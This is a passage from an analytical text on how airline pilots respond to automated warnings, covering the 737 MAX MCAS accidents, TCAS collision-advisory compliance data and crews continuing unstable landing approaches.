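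On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian 302 did use the cutout switches, shortly after discussing them. By then the captain had partly countered MCAS's first nose-down movement and fully countered the second, which still left the aircraft out of trim. The switches stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer stayed in a nose-down position, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, a sign that someone had restored power to the motor. The inputs also reset MCAS, which trimmed the nose down again five seconds later, and the aircraft began to pitch down.

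Recorder data can't show why the crew restored power. They may have found it too hard to trim by hand. The FAA knew of concerns that the force needed to turn the trim wheel had contributed to the accidents, and it required an analysis and tests. Boeing used the results to show that the aircraft met the requirements up to its maximum operating speeds, but those results don't establish how hard the wheel was for this crew to turn.

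The crew of Lion Air 610 did not use the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian 302 did, but this did not prevent the crash, and they eventually turned the power back on. Anyone who counted only whether crews used the cutout would record the Ethiopian flight as a success. The two failures need different remedies. Clearer warnings or better training might have led the Lion Air crew to use the switches. The Ethiopian crew needed the stabilizer to be in trim before they cut the power, or a switch that disabled MCAS but kept electric trim working.

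Using the cutout switches on a healthy aircraft would have had a fairly minor consequence. The crew would have had to trim by hand, as the first Lion Air crew did for the rest of their flight. This was a reason to use the switches on mere suspicion, but a crew first had to suspect the trim system, and much of what they saw and heard suggested other problems.

### Too many alerts and too little time

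The false sensor reading set off a stick shaker, which warned of a stall, and speed and altitude alerts, which suggested faulty instruments. The crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. Only the runaway stabilizer checklist included the instruction to use the cutout switches.

The NTSB cited research in which several competing alerts used up people's mental resources and narrowed their attention, so that they responded late or dealt with the wrong thing first. FAA researchers had already warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could make it hard to find the primary failure. After Air France 447 crashed in 2009, French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes. The human-factors researcher Endsley, testifying to Congress, cited a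 study that listed 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The list leaves out crews who coped, so it gives no failure rate, but it suggests that the MAX crews' difficulties were not unusual.

Even one clear warning takes time to act on. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a literature review for the FAA, cite simulator studies from the early 1980s of alerts that demanded immediate action:

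2–3 seconds to detect + 5–6 to decide + 1–2 to begin responding = 8–11 seconds

At that pace, a pilot would begin to respond at about the time the first MCAS movement was ending. Expected response times differ by system. For the collision warnings in the next section, the FAA expects pilots to begin their manoeuvre within 5 seconds.

Pilots respond more slowly when they don't understand what the automation is doing. In a French simulator study that the review describes, an automated system unexpectedly levelled the aircraft off during a descent. Only 7 of 16 pilots assessed the situation correctly, and they took 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added a cue showing the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, pilots responded faster, and all of them responded appropriately. The participants came from an aerospace engineering school, and some had as little as 15 hours'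 experience with automated functions, so airline crews might do better. But Cardosi and colleagues advise treating simulator performance as a best case, because fatigue, workload and many other factors can make real performance worse.

Shock can slow people further. Researchers usually distinguish startle, a reflex set off by something sudden and intense, from surprise, which occurs when events differ from what people expect. A stick shaker that starts at takeoff could cause both. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013), in *Pathological Reactions*, drew on pilot interviews, accident reports and a simulator experiment, and noted that some airline pilots in recent accidents had responded ineffectively or failed to react in time.

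A larger but less direct study, *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, searched 38,655 confidential incident reports from 2012 to 2022 for words related to startle and surprise and found them in 2,642 (6.8%). Loss of control was 2.4 times more common in those reports, and pil fatigue and heavy workload were also overrepresented. The researchers concluded that fatigue and workload make startle reactions riskier and more severe. The data fit this explanation, but pilots who have just lost control of an aircraft are also more likely to describe the event as startling.

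Longer checklists are unlikely to solve this. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that automated aircraft now have too many possible states for "if this, then that" instructions to cover. They want pilots trained to adapt to the unexpected. That seems sensible when pilots have minutes to think, but it would be a weak defence against a fault they must respond to correctly within 10 seconds.

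### Was it poor airmanship?

There is a serious case for placing more of the blame on training and flying skill. The runaway-stabilizer procedure already existed, and it worked for the crew that landed. The Lion Air 610 crew had more than six minutes and over 20 nose-down movements to recognise the pattern. Before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had also issued an emergency directive, dated November 7, 2018, describing the symptoms and instructing crews to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. According to Claims Journal (2020), a January 2020 review found the FAA's certification system effective overall and recommended that the agency improve its pilot-training standard to make flying safer in other countries.

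The FAA was somewhat reassured by the first Lion Air flight, and concluded that an average crew that did not already know about the fault could diagnose it and handle it with existing procedures. But only two crews had faced the fault by then, and one of them had died. With one success in two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed countered several stabilizer movements before they used the cutout switches. If certification requires an immediate response, that crew's flight is evidence against the design's safety case, because they survived despite responding more slowly than it allowed.

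Training also can't fully explain what happened on Ethiopian 302, whose pilots identified the right switches and used them. It might have taught them to retrim fully before cutting the power, and to leave the power off. But a crew can practise this only if their instructors know how MCAS behaves. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the board's report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report therefore doesn't establish whether they were at fault.

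Better-trained crews would probably have had better chances, which supports training pilots but does not justify certifying a system that needs them to react quickly. The NTSB cited a widely accepted principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error. A design violates that principle if a fault can destroy the aircraft after a few slow or partial corrections, however good the average crew is.

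### Taking the deadline away

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019 and approved its return to service on November 18, 2020. For the redesign, it set a new requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

MCAS now compares both sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. The sensors differed by about 20, 20 and 59 degrees on the three flights, so this change alone should have prevented all three emergencies. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and using the trim switch no longer resets it. Another limit stops MCAS before the stabilizer can overpower the elevator. While reviewing the system, Boeing and the FAA found another, extremely unlikely computer failure that would have needed a timely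 response from the crew. Boeing added a monitor that detects the resulting erroneous commands and stops them automatically.

The cutout switches and crew procedures remain. Boeing added or revised eight of the procedures, and the FAA required special training for US airline pilots. But the crew's use of the switches is no longer the main protection against a false sensor reading.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, most of which applied to more than the MAX. It first asked the FAA to make Boeing consider every alert that might accompany an unwanted control movement, and improve the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The second recommendation was to extend this to other US-certified airliners, and the third was to notify foreign regulators. The fourth and fifth were to develop sound methods of checking assumptions about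 pilot responses and to incorporate those methods into regulations and guidance. The last two were to develop design standards for cockpit systems that show crews which failure to deal with first, and then to require that such systems be installed.

Progress on the methods has been slow. In December 2020, Congress ordered an expert review of the assumptions, including how long pilots take to respond when several warnings conflict. More than two years later, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) found still no guidance on how to validate such assumptions with a structured human-factors method. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) proposed that industry create such a method. The method should test crews with failures in combination as well as alone, and record what the designers assumed so that others can check it later.

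The group has since published parts of such a method. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes how to predict the mistakes a crew might make. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) covers how to choose pilots who resemble the eventual users in training, experience and language, and recommends involving them early in development, when a design is cheaper to change. Both documents are non-binding and come from the industry whose assumptions they are meant to test.

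Cardosi and colleagues point out that test pilots are poor predictors of how ordinary crews behave, so the choice of pilots for an evaluation matters. US law now requires certain FAA evaluations to include airline pilots of varying experience, some of them from foreign carriers. Several of the ten FAA staff the researchers interviewed worried that foreign pilots would make results harder to interpret, because the agency does not control their training. The concern is valid, but both accident crews flew for foreign airlines, and an evaluation that leaves such pilots out may miss some of the variation it needs to find.

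FAA evaluations of pilot training requirements also test too few crews, usually only two or three when they use live crews. If one crew in five would mishandle a failure, three crews would all handle it correctly about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and the evaluation would miss the problem. Published data cannot make up for the small samples, because manufacturers treat most of their measurements of pilot response times as proprietary. The FAA was still compiling such data in 2024.

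## Airliner collision warnings and the pilots who must follow them

Airliner collision warnings are usually right, unlike the software that the 737 MAX crews had to stop, and the danger comes from pilots who respond late, weakly or not at all. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off if one is on course to come too close. On most airliners TCAS can't move the controls, so it is an approval design, in which a pilot who does nothing has in effect rejected the instruction.

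### From "traffic" to "climb"

TCAS estimates when two aircraft will be closest to each other. It issues a traffic advisory about 20 to 48 seconds before that point, depending on altitude. A recorded voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft and get ready to act. If the aircraft keep converging, a resolution advisory follows about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. It gives an instruction about vertical speed, never a turn. When both aircraft carry the full system, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

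The designers assumed that a pilot starts to respond to an advisory within 5 seconds, according to SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a requirements document from Europe's air traffic research programme. They also assumed that the pilot then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed, typically 1,500 feet per minute. If the advisory changes, they assumed the pilot starts the new manoeuvre within 2.5 seconds.

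An aircraft in level flight needs about 3 seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest point, a pilot who responds as assumed will have moved the aircraft about 460 feet up or down by then. A pilot who takes 5 seconds longer will have moved it about 335 feet.

Pilots have little freedom to disregard a collision advisory. Crews should follow one unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence over the advisory, but a conflicting instruction from an air traffic controller does not. Seeing the other aircraft is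 not a valid reason to disregard an advisory either, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a 2017 EUROCONTROL survey of pilots. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory is effectively taking responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

The priority of TCAS over controllers was less clear in 2002. On the night of July 1, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet converged at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend,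 and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the warning and were manoeuvring well before the deadline. They had two incompatible instructions and had already begun to obey the controller's. He could not see the advisories and didn't know that he was contradicting one. Half a minute was too short to resolve the conflict, so the crew needed a rule they had settled on beforehand.

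A clear rule has not stopped every crew from following a controller's instruction over a collision advisory. In June 2011, a controller's error put a Hahn Air business jet on a conflicting course with an airliner over Switzerland. *TCAS RA Survey* describes how the jet's crew, both experienced management pilots, followed a controller's clearance to descend while they had an advisory to climb. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Investigators found no explanation for the crew's choice.

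### A year of European radar data

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines how often crews comply, using 12 months of Eurocontrol radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 first resolution advisories, about one for every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years.

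The researchers kept the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, since shorter ones may end before a pilot can respond. They could not assess 144 of these, because the radar messages did not include the vertical speeds that the crew had to avoid. For the rest, their original Method A compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one after 8, 12 and 16 seconds.

FlightGlobal, reporting on the first version of the study, said crews had followed 38% of advisories at 8 seconds and flown opposite to 33%. Associations of pilots and controllers said the trend "remains alarming". Edition 2.2, published later, corrects the counts slightly and adds a more forgiving Method B, which has no 16-second check. The percentages below are based on the counts in edition 2.2.

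| | A, 8 s | A, 12 s | A, 16 s | B, 8 s | B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 706 | 894 | 803 |
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | No such category | No such category | No such category | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 20% | 4% | 11% |

Method A ignores what the aircraft was doing when the advisory came. Suppose that an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute and the crew get an instruction to climb at 1,500. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at 0.25 g, which adds about 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the vertical speed is

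−1,500 + 3 × 483 ≈ −51 feet per minute

The aircraft is still descending slightly, so the model pilot fails the 8-second check. Method B counts this pilot as following the warning because it allows for the reaction time, the limit on acceleration, and a margin of 300 feet per minute for radar error.

The methods also define "opposite" differently. Method A can count a response as opposite just because the aircraft is still moving in the wrong direction, while Method B requires the crew to have changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of Method A's opposite cases resembled one in which a fast-moving aircraft levelled off late, so saying that a third of crews did the reverse of what they should have done is misleading. But Method B's 1% is not entirely reassuring, because it leaves out crews who keep descending after an instruction to climb,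 whom Method B counts as "no response".

Under Method A, compliance improved a lot between 8 and 12 seconds but apparently not at all between 12 and 16, once the mix of advisories is held constant. The unadjusted figures rise steadily, but the later checks include only advisories that were still active. Instructions to climb or descend, which crews followed least often, made up 26% of assessed cases at 8 seconds and 11% at 16. If the mix had stayed as it was at 8 seconds, crews would have followed about 53% of advisories at 12 seconds and 52% at 16.

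At 8 seconds, crews followed only 24% of instructions to climb or descend under Method A, and 31% under Method B. In 29 cases another instruction to climb or descend replaced the first advisory, and crews followed the new instruction correctly in 9. Poor responses seem to have brought aircraft closer together. Among the few close encounters after a single instruction to descend, the average vertical gap was 407 feet when the crew followed it (4 cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (12 cases) and 60 feet when they were going the wrong way (2 cases).

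The radar system updated every four seconds, so the timing is approximate. Radar also can't show why a crew did not comply, and the study did not investigate the reasons. The pilots may have seen the other aircraft, obeyed a controller, misunderstood the instruction or flown the manoeuvre incorrectly. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary revised in March 2025, still gave the same compliance figures. It noted that onboard recordings might show which method is better, but that logistical, commercial and legal obstacles usually keep researchers from getting them.

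### Better results in a simulator

At Georgia Tech, Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found much higher average compliance. Airline pilots flew a simulator in busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, under the direction of an air traffic controller. The researchers urged them to use their best judgement. The pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs.

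If every run counts equally, pilots in the other 32% of runs still complied about 89% of the time. Most lapses were therefore probably brief, although even a brief lapse could matter a good deal if it came just before the aircraft were closest.

The simulator figures can't be compared directly with the European ones. Instructions to climb in the radar study lasted 13 seconds on average, so a pilot who took the permitted 5 seconds to react would have been out of compliance for 38% of that time. The simulator measure presumably allowed some time for pilots to react, or else many of the aircraft were already moving as required. The simulator pilots were probably also expecting traffic.

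### Refusal or poor execution?

Crews who never responded to an instruction to climb or descend had probably either refused it or failed to notice or understand it. Under Method B, the radar data show 41 crews who had not responded to such an instruction at 8 seconds and still had an active advisory at 12. If they had merely been slow, many of them should have started responding by then, but only one had begun to move in the right direction, and four had moved in the wrong one. With level-off advisories, 11 of 14 unresponsive crews began to respond during the same four seconds.

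Level-off advisories, which made up 65% of the total, can lead to a milder kind of override. TCAS doesn't take account of the altitude at which a crew have permission to level off, so an aircraft climbing fast towards that altitude can trigger an advisory against another aircraft flying safely 1,000 feet above that level. The crew know they are about to level off anyway, and Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often wait until they reach their permitted altitude to do so. The aircraft will usually level off as planned, which makes the habit hard to break, but waiting leaves less room for error if either aircraft misses its altitude.

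Pilots gave their reasons for not following advisories in the 2017 survey, which drew 3,800 voluntary responses from 90 countries. The responses led to an estimate that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories. In 45% of those cases (about 5% of all advisories), pilots decided not to comply because they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Around 38% of the unfollowed advisories might have had legitimate explanations, such as closeness to the ground or an advisory too short to act on. The survey probably understates the problem, since pilots may be reluctant to admit a refusal and may not know that they responded too weakly.

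Pilots who reject an advisory because they have the traffic in sight are using information that the system lacks, although their choice resembles algorithm aversion. But they may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the other crew may be relying on them to comply. In November 2011, the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 reported keeping another 757 in sight while they continued to descend against an instruction to climb. The other crew, who had responded correctly to their own advisory, then got a new one to reverse their descent and climb.

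Pilots seem to respond poorly more often than they fail to respond at all. Under Method B at 8 seconds, 35% of responses were too weak or excessive, while 10% were absent or opposite, and only some of that 10% could have been deliberate. The gap was smaller for instructions to climb or descend, where 42% of responses were too weak or excessive and 27% were absent or opposite. Separation depends most on these instructions, so refusal may contribute more to the risk than its overall share suggests.

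Some mistakes came from the design of the warning. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which didn't make clear which way to adjust, and some pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. The current version uses "Level off, level off". *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997), a simulator study of parallel landing approaches, found that pilots agreed with alerts more often when the cockpit display was consistent with them. Pritchett and Fleming later changed the traffic display and found no significant effect on compliance.

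Training has had more success. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes a simulator programme that gave pilots conflicting information from TCAS and air traffic control, and their compliance in these conflicts rose. Ordinary training covers the harder cases inconsistently. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise crossing advisories, in which the aircraft must pass through the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

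### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

On most aircraft, a pilot who gets a resolution advisory from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, must disconnect the autopilot and fly a precise manoeuvre using a relatively unfamiliar indicator. FlightGlobal reported that pilots often over-react as a result. Airbus therefore connected TCAS to the autopilot.

According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic advisory arms the autopilot/flight director TCAS function, and a resolution advisory engages it. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre, aiming for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute beyond the minimum so that the crew can easily see it is complying. For a level-off, it aims for zero. The manoeuvre starts within 3 to 5 seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. The crew monitor it and can take over at any time.

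The connection changes the pilot's role from approving the response to vetoing it, so the aircraft now follows the advisory by default even if the pilot is distracted or startled. SESAR would let crews block the automatic response in advance only by switching TCAS to a mode that gives just traffic advisories. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found that mode in use on 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%), and they believed most of these crews had selected it by mistake.

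The SESAR researchers also simulated automatic responses with different delays and accelerations. An autopilot that started within 3 seconds and accelerated at 0.15 g or more reduced the collision rate in every scenario, including those in which only half of the aircraft had the function and those in which a fifth of crews disengaged it and ignored the advisory. An autopilot that took 5 seconds to start needed 0.30 g to do the same.

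There is less evidence from real flights. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and reported that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This suggests few pilots use the veto, but Airbus did not give the number of advisories or say how accurately the aircraft followed them. As of September 2021, airlines had enabled the function on only about a third of A320-family and A330 aircraft. The radar study did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it, and found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

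In the Georgia Tech simulator, automatic responses increased the share of runs with full compliance, but in crossing climbs they greatly reduced the share of time that pilots complied. Some pilots may have taken over when they saw the autopilot heading for the other aircraft's altitude. If so, they overrode the autopilot during the kind of manoeuvre that crews practise least.

Airbus has another autopilot function meant to prevent unnecessary level-off advisories. If a traffic advisory comes when the aircraft is close to its target altitude, the function reduces the vertical speed early so that TCAS no longer predicts a collision. On aircraft without this function, pilots can do the same by selecting a lower vertical speed as they approach the altitude, but they have to remember to do it.

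## Abandoning an unstable landing approach

A collision advisory gives a crew about half a minute at most. Pilots who are coming in to land too fast, too high or out of line with the runway usually have longer. They are always supposed to go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. A go-around is a slow-down that the crew must start themselves, and if nobody calls for one, the landing goes ahead. Airlines therefore decide in advance that a crew must go around if its approach is "unstable" at a certain height, but almost all crews in that position land anyway.

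### The stability check

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint the criteria that the Flight Safety Foundation recommended in 2000. The main ones are that the aircraft:

- is on the correct flight path and needs only small corrections to stay there
- is flying at its reference landing speed or up to 20 knots faster
- has its wheels and flaps set for landing
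- is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute
- has suitable engine power set, with all checklists complete.

A flight must meet the criteria for a stable approach by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear conditions. If it fails them at any point after that, the crew must go around immediately.

An airliner on a normal approach descends at about 700 feet per minute, so it is about 86 seconds from the ground at 1,000 feet and 43 seconds at 500 feet. Crews can still abandon the landing below 500 feet, even after touching down, until they deploy the thrust reversers that slow the aircraft.

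### Where the 3% figure comes from

Blajev and Curtis report that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that 95% to 97% of crews continue these to a landing. This is consistent with the often-quoted figure that crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, but Blajev and Curtis took their figures from earlier work, published between 2011 and 2013. The Flight Safety Foundation has also cited Airbus and FAA studies in which crews abandoned 2% to 3% of unstable approaches.

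The project's own flight data allow a rough check. They contain more than 1,500 go-arounds in almost 500,000 flights, or 0.29% of approaches, including go-arounds made for other reasons, such as a controller's instruction. If 4% of these approaches were unstable, crews abandoned at most 7% of them, even if every go-around followed an unstable approach. The true figure could be 3% or somewhat higher, but it is far below full compliance.

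Reported compliance varies around the average. Most organisations that tracked it told the project, off the record, that it was 3% to 5%, but a couple of airlines claimed nearly 100%. Definitions of an unstable approach also vary. Most airlines' rules require a go-around if the aircraft breaks one criterion, but in an FAA data programme, an approach counts as unstable only if the aircraft breaks more than two.

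### Why experience teaches crews to continue

Continuing is very rarely disastrous. In a million flights, about 40,000 approaches are unstable and crews land from about 38,800 of them. IATA (2026) reports 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. According to Blajev and Curtis, about 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. Multiplying these gives

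1.32 × 0.65 × 0.26 ≈ 0.22 accidents per million flights

or one for roughly every 170,000 unstable approaches that crews continue. The figures come from different periods, so this is only an order of magnitude. It makes an unstable approach about nine times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident. Yet a pilot who flew 400 approaches a year for 30 years, and landed from every unstable one, would have only about a 0.3% chance of such an accident.

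A pilot like that would have landed safely from hundreds of unstable approaches. Blajev and Curtis call the result "normalization of deviance", in which people who repeatedly break a rule without harm come to see breaking it as normal.

Flight data show what professionals do when failure is real but extremely rare. Laboratory experiments like the luggage-screening one can't easily reproduce those conditions, because their aids fail too often. However, flight data don't show what would have happened if a crew had chosen differently, so nobody can use them to sort the 97% into reckless and reasonable decisions, which requires an experiment with known right answers.

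### Crews' reasons for continuing

To find out why crews continue, the project commissioned an online survey from the Presage Group, the firm where Curtis worked. The 2,340 respondents had a median of 10,000 flight hours. Each described either their most recent unstable approach that ended in a landing or their most recent go-around. If a pilot had experienced both within five years, the researchers chose one at random, so that differences in the answers would not simply reflect differences between the pilots. The table compares these randomly assigned groups.

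| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Anticipated a go-around (1–6) | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Confident of flying a go-around well (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Influence of pressure from peers or the profession (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Felt they had made the right decision (1–6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

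All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in confidence. Most pilots who continued believed they had the aircraft under control. Doubts about their ability to fly a go-around don't seem to explain their choice.

Pilots in the second group also talked less about going around. Only 46% said that the crew had discussed it. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described an unstable landing.

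Some of the difference in perceived risk was probably accurate. Pilots who went around were more likely than those who landed to report a contaminated runway (12% against 6%), wind shear (20% against 13%) or too little visual reference (19% against 10%). Crews may therefore have been abandoning the more dangerous approaches. But pilots who landed tended to agree that they should not have made that decision, with an average score of 4.15 out of 6, against 1.43 for those who went around. Pilots gave these answers months or years later, about an event labelled unstable in the survey, so they may have felt some pressure to express regret.

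Having little time to decide and feeling pressure to arrive on time are separate explanations for continuing an unstable approach, and the survey gives only modest support to either. Pilots who continued made the decision at an average height of 843 feet, 72 seconds from the ground at a normal rate of descent. About half reported descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute, which would leave less than 51 seconds. That is still longer than crews have to respond to a collision advisory, and they need only recognise that the aircraft is outside known limits. Time pressure may matter more earlier in the approach, since 35% reported a late clearance or poor directions from air traffic control, which can leave a crew rushing to slow down and descend.

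Commercial pressure, such as schedules and passengers' connections, scored only 1.60 out of 4 among pilots who continued. Pressure from the company scored 1.25 and did not differ significantly between the groups. Pilots may not want to admit that a schedule influenced them, or may not notice that it did. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, reviews a related explanation, that people absorbed in one task fail to switch to another. A crew close to landing could be reluctant to abandon the approach even without schedule pressure.

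Company norms probably contribute. Fewer than half of the pilots who recalled continuing said that their company reprimanded crews for unstable approaches. A second survey, of 128 airline managers, suggests that many companies did not know how often their crews broke the rule. Only 27% estimated compliance across the industry, and their estimates averaged 20%. Many airlines' monitoring programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, so managers don't hear about many breaches of their own policies. The managers who answered were a small, self-selected group, but Blajev and Curtis suspected that those who ignored the invitation were even less engaged.

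### Warnings about the runway ahead

Software can give a warning that a crew member fails to give. Runway-overrun alerting systems compare the distance an aircraft needs to stop with the runway available. *Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting Systems (ROAAS)* (2025), a position paper from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), says the in-flight calculation should account for the aircraft's energy, its planned landing configuration and the condition of the runway. The federation also wants warnings after touchdown.

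Small errors can add up to a much longer landing. Blajev and Curtis quote FAA rules of thumb that a landing needs an extra 500 feet of wet runway for every 10 knots of excess speed, 200 feet for every 10 feet of excess height at the start of the runway, and 250 feet for every second the aircraft floats before touching down. If the effects simply add, an aircraft that is 20 knots too fast and 20 feet too high, and then floats for 3 seconds, needs another 2,150 feet, which few pilots could work out during the landing.

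Airbus's system gives a visual "Runway too short" alert from 400 feet and a spoken one at 200 feet, about 17 seconds from the ground at a normal rate of descent. Blajev and Curtis consider a go-around the only option at that point, except in the most dire emergency. Honeywell's SmartLanding checks whether the approach is stable and, if not, announces "Unstable, unstable" by 300 feet. It can also announce "Deep landing" if the aircraft has not touched down within the distance the airline allows. Much like a soft stop in hospital software, these alerts leave the user to act.

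*CS-25 Amendment 24*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires overrun alerts on new designs of large aeroplane. EASA has also proposed requiring them on every large airliner built after a set date, including existing designs. In the United States, the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group has strongly recommended that the FAA adopt the European rule for new designs. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reports one of the latest system approvals.

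There is much less evidence about how automatic alerts affect crews. Blajev and Curtis thought that these alerts could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions, but they based this on the psychology of the decision rather than on a comparison of flights with and without the alerts. In the closest experiment, *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches*, Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) built a different kind of tool, an assistant that predicts an unstable approach before the aircraft reaches the stability check. Several airline pilots flew 24 approaches with it in a simulator. The researchers concluded that it could improve compliance with go-around rules, but that when the approach was too fast, it did not fully achieve its other aim of preventing avoidable go-arounds. A small trial in which pilots know that researchers are studying their approaches can't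 show whether they would heed the same warning on an ordinary working day.

### Is the rule too strict?

Many pilots believe the criteria classify too many harmless approaches as unstable. A pilot writing in Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2* admits he continued while still turning onto the final approach, knowing the aircraft would be stable by 400 feet. He thinks most pilots fail to go around because they don't find the rules credible.

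The arithmetic sometimes supports continuing the approach. Suppose an aircraft with a reference landing speed of 140 knots passes 1,000 feet in cloud at 165 knots. It is 5 knots over the limit, so the crew must go around. But an airliner with its wheels and landing flaps down typically loses about 15 knots per nautical mile on a normal descent path. At that rate, the aircraft would slow to 140 knots by 500 feet.

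Going around has its own dangers. A short-haul pilot might do it only once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. One in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The project's reviewers also examined 64 go-arounds from published accident and incident reports and judged 43 of them risky. In 34 of those, the risk came from how the pilots handled the go-around, most often because they did not start the climb properly. The reviewers did not pick the cases at random, so these counts don't show how often go-arounds go wrong. Blajev and Curtis note that go-around accidents are less common than landing accidents but kill more people per accident.

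If 4% of approaches are unstable and crews now abandon 3% of those, full compliance would raise the overall go-around rate from 0.29% to about 4.2%, roughly a fourteenfold increase. On the earlier estimate, continuing an unstable approach leads to about 6 accidents per million. Going around every time would reduce accidents only if the go-around and the second approach together caused fewer than that. More practice might make go-arounds safer, and crews who expected to have to go around might slow down earlier.

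The benefit of compliance is also less certain than claimed. Curtis, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, multiplied the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% of those that a go-around could prevent, and concluded that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents. But the project report attributes the 83% to a study of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the end or side of the runway. Excursions made up 33% of accidents, so the same multiplication would give 27%. About half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach, so those crews would have passed the check and needed to go around later.

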